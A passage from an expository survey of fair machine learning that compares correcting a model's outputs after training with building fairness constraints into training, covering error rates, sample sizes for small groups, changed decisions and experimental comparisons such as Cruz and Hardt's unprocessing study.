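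If the estimated maps send scores from several groups to the same fair score, the weighted average of those scores must equal the fair score, as 0.4 and 1.8 average to 1.1 in the earlier example with uniform scores. Fukuchi warns that searching for maps under this condition may be computationally difficult. Penalizing violations of the condition may be more practical, but Fukuchi leaves the convergence rate of that version open.

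A separate fairness bound depends on the error in the maps but not on the error in the regression, as with the earlier barycenter correction.

The theorem assumes that outcomes are bounded and that scores have a density, which rules out ties. It also assumes that the university knows nothing in advance about how the groups differ or how outcomes depend on the characteristics, and that the average of two possible regression functions is also possible. The slope of every map must lie between 1/L and L. In the uniform example, the slopes are 1.5 and 0.75. The scores must also satisfy a *Poincaré-type inequality*, which limits how much a function of the score can vary across a group without changing at scores that people have. This excludes a group whose scores form two clumps with a gap between them.

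#### A million records

How quickly a regression improves with more data depends on how complicated the true function is. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2017) studies functions built in stages from simpler ones. For these functions, the speed depends on how many variables each simpler function uses, which we can call the effective dimension. If the expected test result is a sum of separate curves for grades, income and so on, the effective dimension is one, regardless of how many variables the application form collects.

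With smoothness β (roughly the number of derivatives) and t effective dimensions, the squared error of regression is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+t)}$. A transport map has a single input, so with smoothness γ its squared error is of order $n^{-2\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$. For smoothness 2 in both cases, five effective dimensions and a million records, this gives

$$n^{-4/9}\approx0.002\quad\text{for the regression,}\qquad n^{-4/5}\approx0.00002\quad\text{for the map.}$$

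Up to constants, learning the correction adds about 1% to the error of learning the regression. Splitting the data adds more error, since fitting the regression on half the records raises its error by about 36%. The second step doesn't use outcomes, so a university with enough forms from applicants without test results could avoid splitting its data by learning the maps from those forms.

Fukuchi's preprint gives the regression exponent as β/(2β + t), without the factor of 2 in the numerator, which would turn the 0.002 into 0.05. This looks like a slip, because Fukuchi measures squared error, and Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, give β/(2β + t) as the rate for the estimated function itself. Fukuchi also remarks that, at equal smoothness, regression is the harder task whenever the effective dimension exceeds one.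 That threshold fits the exponent with the 2, since without the 2 regression would be harder even in one dimension.

#### Comparison with the earlier bound

Chzhen and colleagues had already bounded the error of their barycenter correction by the largest of three terms: the error of the original estimate, the error in the groups' score distributions, and the error in the groups' shares of the population. The last two fall as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of unlabeled examples. Fukuchi considers the new bound an improvement because it can fall faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

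However, Chzhen and colleagues bound the average absolute error, while Fukuchi bounds the average squared error. For a million records, $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.001, whereas a squared error of 0.00002 corresponds to a typical error of 0.004 per prediction, so Chzhen and colleagues' bound is tighter for absolute error in this example. Fukuchi's is tighter for squared error, because if predictions lie in a range of length one, an average absolute error of 0.001 guarantees only that the average squared error is at most 0.001.

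The clearer gain is that Fukuchi's assumptions are weaker. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the density of the scores is bounded above and below, and that large errors in the original estimate are exponentially rare for almost every applicant. Fukuchi replaces the density bounds with the Poincaré-type inequality and needs only the regression's average squared error to be small.

#### Linear models

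The rate is simpler if each group follows its own linear model. *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model* (Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023) shows that the minimax error under demographic parity is then of order dM/n, where d is the number of characteristics, M is the number of groups and n is the number of records. With 20 characteristics, four groups and 10,000 records, dM/n is 0.008. Here too, demographic parity does not slow learning down, because fitting a separate linear model in each group without any fairness condition gives an error of the same order. Each of those models has d coefficients and about n/M records.

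### Equalized odds and the complexity of the model

Under equalized odds, the fairness error itself can depend on how flexible the model is. Woodworth and colleagues consider a university that picks a yes-or-no rule from a fixed class. It chooses the rule with the fewest errors on its records, among those whose true and false positive rates differ between the groups by at most a small tolerance. Up to constants, and with high probability, this form of in-processing guarantees

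$$\text{excess error}\le\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},\qquad \text{unfairness}\le\sqrt{\frac{V}{nP}} .$$

V is the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension* of the class, a measure of its complexity. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules with 99 features and a constant, it is 100. P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as private-school students who fail the test. (The main text of the paper omits P from the second bound, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

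Complexity matters because a large class contains many rules that look fair on the records only by luck. The search picks the most accurate rule that passes the fairness check. Since unfair rules are often more accurate than fair ones, the search tends to pick a rule that passed by luck.

#### Training first, correcting second

Woodworth and colleagues propose a procedure in two steps. The university trains its rule under the constraint on one half of the records. It then uses the other half for the label correction described earlier. The second half played no part in choosing the rule, and the correction sets only four numbers, so luck has much less influence. Their Theorem 1 guarantees

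$$\text{excess error}\le\sqrt{\frac{V}{nP}},\qquad \text{unfairness}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{nP}},$$

again up to constants. The complexity of the class no longer affects the fairness guarantee.

Suppose V is 100, the rarest combination makes up 5% of the population, and the university tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. Constrained training alone then needs about 800,000 records for its fairness guarantee, while the two-step procedure needs about 8,000. About 400 of those 8,000 belong to the rarest combination, and an admission rate estimated from 400 people has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, at most half the tolerance. Both totals leave out constants, and the ratio of 100 between them is more meaningful than either number.

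The 8,000 records guarantee fairness only. Tossing a coin for every applicant would satisfy equalized odds with no records at all. As we saw earlier, correcting labels can raise the error rate by as much as the unfairness it removes. That is why V and P both appear in the accuracy bound of the two-step procedure. With every constant set to one, the bounds are:

| Records | Procedure | Excess error | Unfairness |
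|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Constrained training alone | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | Training, then correction | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 800,000 | Constrained training alone | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 800,000 | Training, then correction | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With 8,000 records, correcting the trained rule gives it some guarantee of fairness that it lacked, but removes its guarantee of accuracy. These guarantees describe the worst case, and a trained rule may be much fairer than its bound. The university can use the second half of its records to estimate how unfair the trained rule is, and so how much the correction could reduce accuracy.

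#### Whether the dependence on complexity is real

The bound for constrained training is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that complex models need more data. Theorem 2 of Woodworth and colleagues addresses this with a constructed example. For a certain finite class $\mathcal H$ and a certain distribution, the trained rule has, with probability at least one half, an unfairness of at least

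$$\frac{3\log\big((|\mathcal H|-1)/5\big)}{4nP},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of rules in the class. Larger classes therefore do lead to more unfairness in at least one case.

Woodworth and colleagues take this as a sign that their upper bound depends on the right quantities. But the lower bound falls as 1/n, and the upper bound only as $1/\sqrt n$. If the logarithm is 100 and P is again 5%, constrained training needs at least 30,000 records by the lower bound to bring the unfairness down to 5 points. By the upper bound, 800,000 are enough, and the true requirement could be anywhere in between.

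The results still favor using both routes in turn. If the university skips the constraint in training, the correction may have to remove a large gap and add many errors in doing so, as in the entrance-exam example, where it raised the error rate from 10% to 50%. If the university skips the correction, any unfairness that got through training by chance remains. The correction needs only labels, groups and outcomes, so the university can repeat it as new test results arrive, without retraining the model.

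Theorem 1 is about data, however, not computing time. The first step is impractical to compute for most useful classes, and the theorem does not cover the smoother substitutes that developers minimize instead.

### When demographic parity slows a classifier down

The best group-aware classifier under demographic parity only needs a different cutoff for each group. Zeng and colleagues work out how much extra error comes from learning those cutoffs from data when the admission rates of two groups may differ by at most δ.

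Zeng and colleagues first need a suitable measure of error, because an unfair rule can be more accurate than the best fair one. In the earlier example with 80% public-school applicants, the unconstrained rule's error rate is 0.8 percentage points lower than the fair rule's, so its excess risk is negative. They therefore add a penalty for any gap beyond δ. The penalty per unit of gap is t from the cutoff formula, which is the rate at which errors would increase at the optimum if the gap were reduced slightly further. In the example, t is 0.064 and the unconstrained gap is 25 points, so the penalty is 1.6 points and the excess risk with the penalty included is +0.8 points.

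There are then three cases:

1. The most accurate rules already have a gap of at most δ. There is nothing to correct, and the minimax rate is the same as for ordinary classification.
2. Enough applicants have exactly a 50% chance of passing. Admitting or rejecting them makes no difference to accuracy, so the university can close the gap by choosing among them. The rate is again the ordinary one.
3. The gap is too large for either of these to help. The cutoffs have to move, and the university has to estimate how far.

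Fairness can slow learning only in the third case. Suppose the share of people whose probabilities lie within a small distance ε of the cutoffs is of order $\varepsilon^\gamma$, so that a larger γ means fewer people near the cutoffs. If the probabilities have smoothness β and depend on d characteristics, the minimax error is of order

$$n^{-(\gamma+1)\beta/(2\beta+d)}+n^{-(\gamma+1)/(2\gamma)} .$$

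The first term is the error of ordinary classification, and the second comes from estimating t. The second dominates when γ is greater than 1 + d/(2β). (The preprint also requires the share near the cutoffs to be at least of order $\varepsilon^{1/\gamma}$. For γ above 1 this contradicts the upper limit of $\varepsilon^\gamma$, and the rates only make sense if the lower limit is $\varepsilon^\gamma$ too.)

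With four characteristics, smoothness 1, a million records and probabilities spread evenly around the cutoffs (γ = 1), the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.000001, so the fairness constraint adds almost nothing to the error. If γ is 4 instead, the first term falls to 0.00001 and the second rises to about 0.0002, so the constraint accounts for most of the error.

When few people are near the cutoffs, ordinary classification is easy because small errors in the probabilities rarely change a decision. But moving a cutoff then barely changes the admission rates, so the records contain little information about where the cutoff belongs. The constraint therefore slows learning, but only where learning is already fast. In this example, the total error is still about 50 times smaller for γ = 4 than for γ = 1.

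An exception occurs when many people share the same probability and the gap in admission rates jumps as the cutoff passes that probability. If the right cutoff is at such a jump, the university can find it quickly, and the ordinary rate applies again.

The method that attains these rates, FairBayes-DDP+, refines the earlier post-processing search for t. To handle ties, it checks for jumps in the gap and randomizes decisions for people whose estimated probabilities are very close to a cutoff. The proof uses local polynomial regression, which fits a small polynomial around each point, but Zeng and colleagues recommend other methods, such as neural networks, in practice. On the Adult census data, the gap averaged 3.3 percentage points over 1,000 repetitions when they permitted a gap of 4 points, and 0.8 points when they permitted none.

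### Whether in-processing needs more data

None of these theorems shows that in-processing converges more slowly in general. The minimax errors of Fukuchi and of Zeng and colleagues cover both kinds of method, so they show that in the worst case no constrained fit can converge faster than a good correction, though one may converge at the same rate. Theorem 2 of Woodworth and colleagues covers only one training procedure in one constructed case, and their remedy keeps that procedure as its first step.

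Neither route needs less data in every case. For least squares under mean parity, the two routes give identical predictions on any sample, so they need the same amount of data. With instrumental variables, the constrained estimate can be less noisy than the corrected one, although it approaches a different target.

Demographic parity does not involve the outcome, so a university could in principle use unlabeled forms to check it during in-processing as well as post-processing. Equalized odds depends on the test results, so checking it requires labeled forms with either route.

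### Why small groups limit both routes

The fairness error depends mainly on the smallest group, however large the dataset is. For the barycenter correction, Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest difference between two groups in the share above any cutoff is, on average over datasets, at most

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{N+1}},$$

where N is the number of unlabeled forms from the smaller group. This holds for any distribution and any original estimate. Bringing the bound down to 5 percentage points takes about 14,400 forms from the smaller group. If that group makes up 5% of applicants, the university needs about 288,000 forms in total.

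Equalized odds divides the data further, because it compares people with the same outcome. If the rarest combination of group and outcome falls from 5% of the population to 0.5%, the two-step procedure needs ten times as many records, and so does a simple check of a finished rule. Woodworth and colleagues give a test that distinguishes a fair rule from one with a gap of at least α, and the number of records it needs is also proportional to $1/(\alpha^2P)$. With their constants, testing for a gap of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 827,000 records when the rarest combination makes up 5% of the population. The constants are conservative, and a calculation with ordinary standard errors suggests something closer to 35,000. Both numbers are well above the 8,000 in the example, which left out the constants.

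Woodworth and colleagues argue against avoiding the problem by changing the definition of unfairness, for example by weighting each gap by the number of people it affects. Under that definition, a rule could treat people with a particular combination of group and outcome in any way at all and still pass if their share of the population were only a tenth of the tolerance.

Average accuracy also hides the problem. In the regression example with a million records, a group with 5% of the records has a squared error almost four times that of the other group, but it adds only about 0.0004 to the overall average. By contrast, Fukuchi's fairness bound reflects small groups. For two groups, it multiplies the error in the maps by $1/\sqrt{2w_{\min}}$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smaller group's weight. This factor is 1 when the groups have equal weight and about 3.2 when the smaller one has a weight of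 5%.

Splitting the records makes small groups smaller. If 400 students belong to the rarest combination, the two-step procedure trains on about 200 of them and uses the other 200 for the correction. Constrained training on all 400 avoids the split, but a flexible model can then equalize the rates by fitting the peculiarities of those 400 students. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers should actively collect more records and outcomes from minorities, which they might not do if accuracy were the only goal.

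## How each route changes individual predictions

Accuracy and fairness are averages over a population, so two rules can match on both and still give many applicants different decisions. There are at least four ways to measure how far a fair rule departs from the unconstrained one:

- *Movement* is the average distance between a person's fair and unconstrained predictions, such as the mean squared difference.
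- *Changed decisions* are the share of people who get a different yes or no.
- *Rank change* is the share of pairs of people who swap order, either within a group or between groups.
- *Randomness* is how often a second run of the same procedure would give the same person a different decision.

Projection minimizes only how far predictions move, as measured by the distance it uses. In the admissions example, public-school applicants make up 80% of the pool and average 60, while the others average 70. Predicting 62 for everyone gives the smallest mean squared movement, but the average absolute movement is 3.2 points, compared with 2 points if everyone's prediction were 60.

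The projection can also change more decisions than necessary. In the classification example with the same group sizes, the most accurate fair rule is the projection of the true probabilities. It sets cutoffs of 0.46 for public-school applicants and 0.66 for private-school applicants, which changes 8% of decisions. Keeping the public-school cutoff at 0.5 and raising the private-school cutoff to 0.7 also equalizes the admission rates but changes only 5% of decisions, with an error rate of 29.75% instead of 29.55%. When scores are tied, the projection may also randomize some decisions.

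Constrained fitting minimizes the loss on recorded outcomes, so it doesn't directly minimize any of the four measures. Where the squared-loss identity holds, minimizing this loss also minimizes movement from the unconstrained predictions. Otherwise, the fitting problem doesn't take those predictions into account.

### Four changed decisions or sixteen

Suppose ten private-school and ten public-school applicants compete for eight places. The unconstrained rule selects six from private schools and two from public ones, but the university wants four from each. If the university adjusts each group's cutoff, the two lowest-scoring private-school applicants with a place lose it, and the two highest-scoring public-school applicants without a place gain one. This changes four decisions, the fewest needed to give each group four places.

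A retrained model can also select four applicants from each group, but they may not be the same people. If its four private-school choices all come from the original six, two decisions change. If they are the four applicants the old rule rejected, ten change. Among public-school applicants, two decisions change if both original choices are selected again, and six change if neither is. The total number of changed decisions is therefore between 4 and 16. Choosing four at random from each group would change 9.6 decisions on average.

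This range is narrower when the rules are more accurate. Wherever two yes-or-no rules disagree, exactly one is wrong, so they cannot disagree on more cases than their combined number of errors. If each rule makes three errors among the 20 applicants, at most six decisions can differ. Retraining can therefore change the most decisions where outcomes are hard to predict.

### Order within and between groups

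A correction keeps people in the same order within each group if the new score always rises with the old one. Group-specific cutoffs, quantile matching, mean-parity projection and the log-loss formula all have this property. FRAPPÉ can change the order because its correction depends on all the input features, not only the old score. Some reordering is unavoidable when exact demographic parity must be reached without the group label.

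People in different groups can still swap places. In the example with uniform scores, everyone in the second group starts ahead of everyone in the first. After the correction, a first-group member's score of 0.9 rises to 1.85, while a second-group member's score of 1.2 falls to 0.65. Half of all cross-group pairs swap. No method that satisfies demographic parity without ties can avoid this, because a random member of one group must be equally likely to rank above or below a random member of the other.

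In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured reordering on five datasets using *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order. On the Adult income data, tau between the scores of an adversarially trained network and those of an unconstrained one was 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, so about one pair in ten swapped places. Another in-processing method swapped about one in six. On the law school data, this second method reversed the order almost completely, which looks more like a failure of the implementation than an effect of fairness.

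Some reordering would happen without any constraint, since two networks trained on the same data rarely rank people identically. Reordering also doesn't always make the ranking worse. On Adult, the chance that a high earner outranked a low earner rose from 81.1% to 83.4% among women and from 82.6% to 84.3% among men, but Goethals and her co-authors had not tuned the original network, so it may have had room for improvement.

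The post-processing methods all have a tau of 1 because they leave the scores unchanged. This means little for random label flipping, since the final decisions may not follow the scores. Goethals and colleagues point out that a high-scoring applicant can lose a place while a low-scoring applicant from the same group gains one.

### Similar people, different predictions

*Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Xu and Strohmer examine whether the best predictors under demographic parity can satisfy it. The strict version, *K-Lipschitz* fairness, limits the difference between any two people's corrected predictions to K times the difference between their original scores, regardless of their groups. Two people with the same score must therefore get the same prediction.

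In the example with uniform scores, a score of 1 is the highest in the first group and the lowest in the second. The correction changes it to 2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Xu and Strohmer prove under mild assumptions that this conflict is general. Unless the original predictions already satisfy parity, neither the best fair predictor nor any of the best partially fair ones is K-Lipschitz. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that the nearest fair correction must use the group label.

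A looser version only requires that predictions differ by less than δ whenever scores differ by less than ε. The full correction can satisfy this if δ is large enough. Xu and Strohmer prove that when it doesn't, some partial correction does, provided ε is smaller than δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5. If the university moves everyone a share s of the way to the fair prediction, the predictions for the two people with a score of 1 end up 1.5s apart. That gap must stay below 0.5, so the university can move predictions just under a third of the way.

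The conflict depends more on whether the predictor uses the group label than on the route. A group-unaware model gives the same prediction to people with identical forms, whether it was corrected after fitting or fitted under the constraint. But it may give different predictions to people with the same chance of success, as with forms A and B in the earlier example.

### Slack-consistency

Many methods permit a limited gap between the groups, called *slack*. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, argue that a person's prediction should move in only one direction as the slack grows, a property they call *slack-consistency*. It ensures, for example, that a person selected under both full fairness and no constraint is also selected at every level of slack in between.

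Correcting a score can violate it. In their first counterexample, two groups of equal size have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In group 1, 60% of the lower-scoring half succeed, the next quarter all fail and the top quarter all succeed. In group 2, only the middle half succeeds. Under demographic parity, the most accurate cutoffs give these results:

| Permitted gap | Selected in group 1 | Selected in group 2 | Error rate |
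|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 10 points | 85% | 75% | 36.5% |
| 25 points | 100% | 75% | 35% |
| 50 points | 25% | 75% | 27.5% |

The rule rejects a member of group 1 with a score of 0.2 under exact parity, selects them with 10 or 25 points of slack, and rejects them again with 50. This happens because the score ranks people who always fail above people who usually succeed. With a little slack, the most accurate change is to select more of the lower half. The rule can select just the top quarter only when there is a lot of slack.

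Even when scores are true probabilities, loosening the fairness constraint can switch decisions about the same people back and forth if the cutoffs can't be random. In another counterexample, which uses equal opportunity, one group has four score levels with success chances of 95%, 52.5%, 20% and 15%, and the other has levels of 45%, 35%, 20% and 10%. If all levels are equally common, the rule rejects people with a 52.5% chance under exact equality. As the permitted gap grows, the rule selects them at 8 points, rejects them at 11, selects them at 40, rejects them at 52 and selects them again at 81.

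If the score is the true probability given the form and group, and the cutoffs can be randomized, Nachum and Jiang prove that post-processing is slack-consistent under demographic parity or equal opportunity. Each group's error rate is a convex function of its selection rate under these conditions, so more slack never moves a group's rate back toward the other's. The partial correction for regression is also slack-consistent because it moves each prediction along a straight line.

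On real data, neither route consistently moved predictions in one direction as the constraint's slack grew. Nachum and Jiang applied group-specific cutoffs to logistic regression scores on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in US communities, and in most cases the cutoffs moved back and forth. They also trained linear models with a single fairness constraint, and in most cases even a group's average prediction did not move in one direction. Some of the reversals in the linear models may be training noise, because the algorithm used small batches of data and a smoothed version of the constraint.

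### Decisions by lot

Equalized odds often requires randomness. Tang and Zhang show that a fixed rule satisfies it only if the rule accepts people who would succeed at the same rate in every group, and people who would fail at the same rate in every group. They consider this unlikely for a rule chosen for its accuracy. A fixed rule could often imitate a lottery by using an irrelevant detail, such as the last digit of family income, but that would be no less arbitrary than a lottery.

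The earlier label correction for equalized odds changes 13.75% of decisions on average, but almost 64% of applicants enter a random draw. Repeating the draw would give a fifth of all applicants a different decision. When the correction chooses randomly between two cutoffs on a score, only people whose scores fall between them enter the draw.

Nachum and Jiang object that random decisions are "capricious" if each person gets one draw and "exploitable" if people can apply again until they succeed. A university can prevent repeated attempts by recording a single draw for each applicant, but the result still depends on luck. Tang and Zhang add that users may turn a random rule back into a fixed one, which is generally unfair. They recommend fairness conditions that account for individuals when the stakes are high.

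*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) presents a method that approximately satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time. Predictive parity requires the same success rate among those selected in each group. To limit the number of people affected, the method then looks for the randomization that flips the fewest labels. On average, it flipped about 6% of labels on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome, a census income dataset.

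These percentages understate the distortion because the count compares decisions with those made under group-specific cutoffs, not with the unconstrained decisions. A competing method that only adjusts cutoffs therefore has a count of zero on COMPAS, even though it reduced the gap in selection rates from 28 percentage points to 6. Jiang and Dobriban acknowledge that the randomization may affect anyone, and suggest that future work confine it to part of the population.

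### Counting whose decisions change

Training can be another source of arbitrary decisions. *Predictive multiplicity* means that models with nearly the same accuracy give the same person conflicting predictions. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, decisions become hard to justify when they depend on which of several equally defensible models an institution uses. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) show in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness methods can increase multiplicity while group fairness and accuracy both look good. They propose combining several models to make predictions more consistent.

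In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network for accuracy on five datasets. They then applied several fairness methods, with settings chosen to give similar accuracy and fairness, and counted the decisions that changed. The table shows the results under demographic parity over ten runs. The first number is the average percentage of people whose decision changed, and the number in parentheses is the percentage whose decision changed in every run.

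| Dataset | Adversarial training | Reductions method | Group cutoffs | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.6 (4.2) | 18.9 (0.1) | 8.6 (8.5) | 11.2 (11.2) |
| Bank | 8.2 (1.2) | 9.4 (0.2) | 3.8 (2.7) | 1.7 (1.7) |
| COMPAS | 16.5 (1.5) | 31.1 (29.7) | 16.0 (13.5) | 13.6 (13.6) |
| Credit | 7.4 (3.1) | 18.4 (under 0.1) | 1.0 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.4) |
| Dutch census | 20.7 (13.0) | 27.4 (under 0.1) | 18.2 (17.3) | 47.7 (47.7) |

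The first two methods are in-processing and the last two post-processing. The reject option flips decisions about which the model is least confident.

Group cutoffs changed fewer decisions than either in-processing method on every dataset, and mostly affected the same people each time. The reductions method was usually the least stable, probably because it chooses randomly between fitted models. On Adult, over a third of its changes also went against the direction parity requires, turning a woman's yes into a no or a man's no into a yes.

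However, the methods were not equally accurate. On COMPAS, the reductions method had an accuracy of 62%, compared with 74% for the original network, so it must have changed at least 12% of decisions. Adversarial training and the reject option were closer in accuracy on every dataset except COMPAS. Compared with adversarial training, the reject option changed far fewer decisions on Bank and Credit, about as many on Adult, and more than twice as many on the Dutch census data.

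The Dutch figure of 47.7% looks wrong. The same paper shows that the reject option lowered men's acceptance rate from 65% to 31% and left women's at 30%. That shift should require changing at most 35% of decisions. Overall, the study's results favor post-processing on this measure, though less uniformly than Krco and colleagues conclude.

They also found little overlap in whose decisions the methods changed. Of the people whose decision at least one method changed, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method. This overlap would be small anyway when one method is as unstable as the reductions method.

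#### Making few changes on purpose

In *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024) design a correction to change few predictions. As an example of where this matters, they give insurance prices that experts have already checked. Their method multiplies the log-odds of each original score by a factor r(x) and penalizes $(r(x)-1)^2$. With a cutoff of one half, a decision can flip only if r is negative, in which case the penalty exceeds 1. The average penalty is therefore at least the share of changed decisions.

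On law school and COMPAS data, the method consistently changed fewer decisions than adversarial training and three other corrections at similar levels of accuracy and fairness. It also uses techniques from in-processing, since it trains on recorded outcomes and enforces fairness with an adversary. In-processing could add a similar penalty, so neither route inherently changes many decisions.

#### How much arbitrariness matters

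*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that multiplicity may affect only a small share of people. For punitive decisions, it supports using the model that rates a person's risk lowest, so that the institution bears the burden when models disagree. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which arbitrariness affects some demographic groups more than others. A fairness method that makes decisions less stable could therefore increase the inequality it is meant to reduce.

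### Leveling down

A rule *levels down* if it achieves equality by making one group worse off without making another better off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects the objection to such rules to Derek Parfit's work on equality, and cites a 2020 result by Hu and Chen that enforcing equality can make every group worse off.

You cannot tell from the number of changed decisions whether a method levels down. In the selection example, choosing two, four or six applicants from each group changes four decisions in every case. When the groups differ in size, minimizing the number of changes can favor leveling down. The cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.7 above change only 5% of decisions because the only changes are rejections in the smaller group.

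On Adult, Krco and colleagues' original network predicted a high income for 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women. The reject option reduced the men's rate to 9.3% and left the women's unchanged. Adversarial training brought both rates to about 14%. But Goethals and colleagues' different implementation of the reject option raised the overall rate on the same dataset from 25% to 39%. Leveling down therefore depends more on the details of the method than on the route.

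*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a *no-harm* condition, under which no group may have a higher expected loss than before. A fairer model can meet this condition if the original model's predictions could be improved. A group-aware Bayes-optimal predictor already has the lowest possible expected loss for each group, so if it is unfair, any fair replacement increases the loss of at least one group. Fixing the number of places, as in the selection example, prevents a different kind of leveling down, in which fewer people are selected overall.

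### When the unconstrained prediction is biased

All four measures use the unconstrained prediction as a reference, but staying close to it is not desirable if the data made it biased. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) similarly objects that a classifier may learn an imbalance in its training data and that post-processing will not fix the underlying problem.

How serious this is depends on whether the bias changes how people rank within each group. Goethals and colleagues give an example in which men and women with the same education are equally capable, but women's recorded chance of a high income is 10% lower at every level of education. The biased score still ranks women correctly among themselves, so cutoffs of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women give the same decisions as a single cutoff of 0.5 on the unbiased probabilities. They prove (Theorem 3.7) that group-specific cutoffs can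 recover all the best fair decisions exactly when the biased score ranks each group's members as the unbiased probabilities would.

If the records understate the ability of mothers but not of other women, the order among women is also wrong. No single cutoff for women can correct that order, so keeping it preserves the bias.

This weakens the case for staying close to the original predictions, but it doesn't show that retraining is better. A constrained fit uses the same biased records, which don't show which women were underrated. Goethals and colleagues note that many fairness methods reorder people within groups without explicitly assuming any bias there. Greater accuracy on those records wouldn't show that retraining is better either, because comparing predictors by their loss assumes that the recorded outcomes are unbiased, as Tang and Zhang point out. Correcting the order within a group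 requires outside information, such as the expert assessments that Brotto and colleagues use.

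## What side-by-side experiments find

Correcting a score afterwards loses no accuracy if the score is close enough to the true probabilities. Only experiments can show whether the scores of ordinary models are that close. Many papers have tested post-processing and in-processing on the same data, but the setups they compare often differ in other ways too.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a university compares two admission rules under equalized odds. The first is a gradient-boosting model (a large collection of small decision trees) trained under the constraint. It is right about 79% of applicants and leaves a gap of 6 percentage points between the groups' error rates. The second is a logistic regression with cutoffs that remove the gap completely, and it is right about 75%. In-processing seems to be worth 4 points of accuracy, but two intermediate rules tell a different story:

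| Base model | Route | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Post-processing | 0 points | 75% |
| Logistic regression | Post-processing | 6 points | 76% |
| Gradient boosting | Post-processing | 6 points | 80% |
| Gradient boosting | In-processing | 6 points | 79% |

Allowing the same gap adds 1 point, and using the same base model adds another 4. Only the last two rows compare the two methods, and in-processing scores 1 point lower than post-processing there. A weak base model can therefore make post-processing look bad even when the correction works well.

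The numbers in this example are invented, but Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that these two differences have confounded earlier comparisons. In-processing methods usually leave some gap in error rates, whereas the post-processing methods in popular software packages could aim only for exact equality.

A sound comparison also needs to give both methods the same access to group labels. Group-specific cutoffs use the label at decision time, so the problem is harder for a constrained model that is not allowed to use it. Tuning matters too, because in-processing methods have more settings, such as penalty strength, and may perform badly at their defaults.

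It is harder to match the data the two methods use. Post-processing needs some records to fit its cutoffs, and in-processing has less to learn from if it can't train on those records. Xian and Zhao avoid this problem. On the Adult income data, they train the base model on 35% of the records and fit the correction on another 35%, while the in-processing methods train on all 70%.

### Eleven thousand models

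To compare methods whose base models differ, Cruz and Hardt (Hardt co-authored the original correction for equalized odds) run the correction in reverse. They take a model trained for fairness and, ignoring fairness, choose the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy. This *unprocessing* shows how accurate the model's underlying scores are. They can then post-process the same scores to target any permitted gap.

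Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without a constraint. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success in every group, the most accurate cutoff is already the same in every group.

To match the fairness level, Cruz and Hardt extended the original correction to partial fairness. Each group gets a point on or below its ROC curve, and no two groups' points may differ by more than the permitted gap in either the true or the false positive rate. Finding the most accurate set of points is again a linear program. In one of their examples, a permitted gap of 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

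The main experiment used five prediction tasks from a large US census survey: income, commuting time, health insurance, change of address and employment. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and the sensitive attribute was race, with four groups. Cruz and Hardt combined four standard models with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods wherever the software allowed it. Including the standard models on their own, they tested 20 algorithms. They trained each one with 50 randomly chosen settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset. They also repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups and ran it once on a medical survey with about 49,000 records, for a total of 11,000 models.

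On each dataset, they then took the following steps:

1. They trained the models on 60% of the records.
2. They unprocessed every model on a validation set with 20% of the records and selected the most accurate one, without looking at fairness.
3. They post-processed this single model on the validation set for a range of permitted gaps, in steps of 1 percentage point.
4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20%.

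On every dataset, the selected model after post-processing was at least as accurate as any other model with the same gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The best in-processing methods were the exponentiated-gradient version of the reductions method and FairGBM, which builds the constraint into gradient boosting. Both pre-processing methods had poor trade-offs. The constrained models varied widely in how much unfairness they left, whereas with post-processing one could aim for a particular gap.

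#### Which model came first

The selected model used gradient boosting on all five census datasets, but only two of these five models were trained without a fairness method. Two others used a pre-processing method and one used an in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt interpret this to mean that those methods produced more accurate scores, but it could also be due to chance. Only 50 of the 300 gradient boosting models on each dataset used no fairness method, so the most accurate one would often be among the other 250 even if the methods made no difference.

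The experiment supports choosing the most accurate scores from any source, including constrained training, and then setting the cutoffs, so it doesn't show that in-processing is useless.

#### Where the result applies

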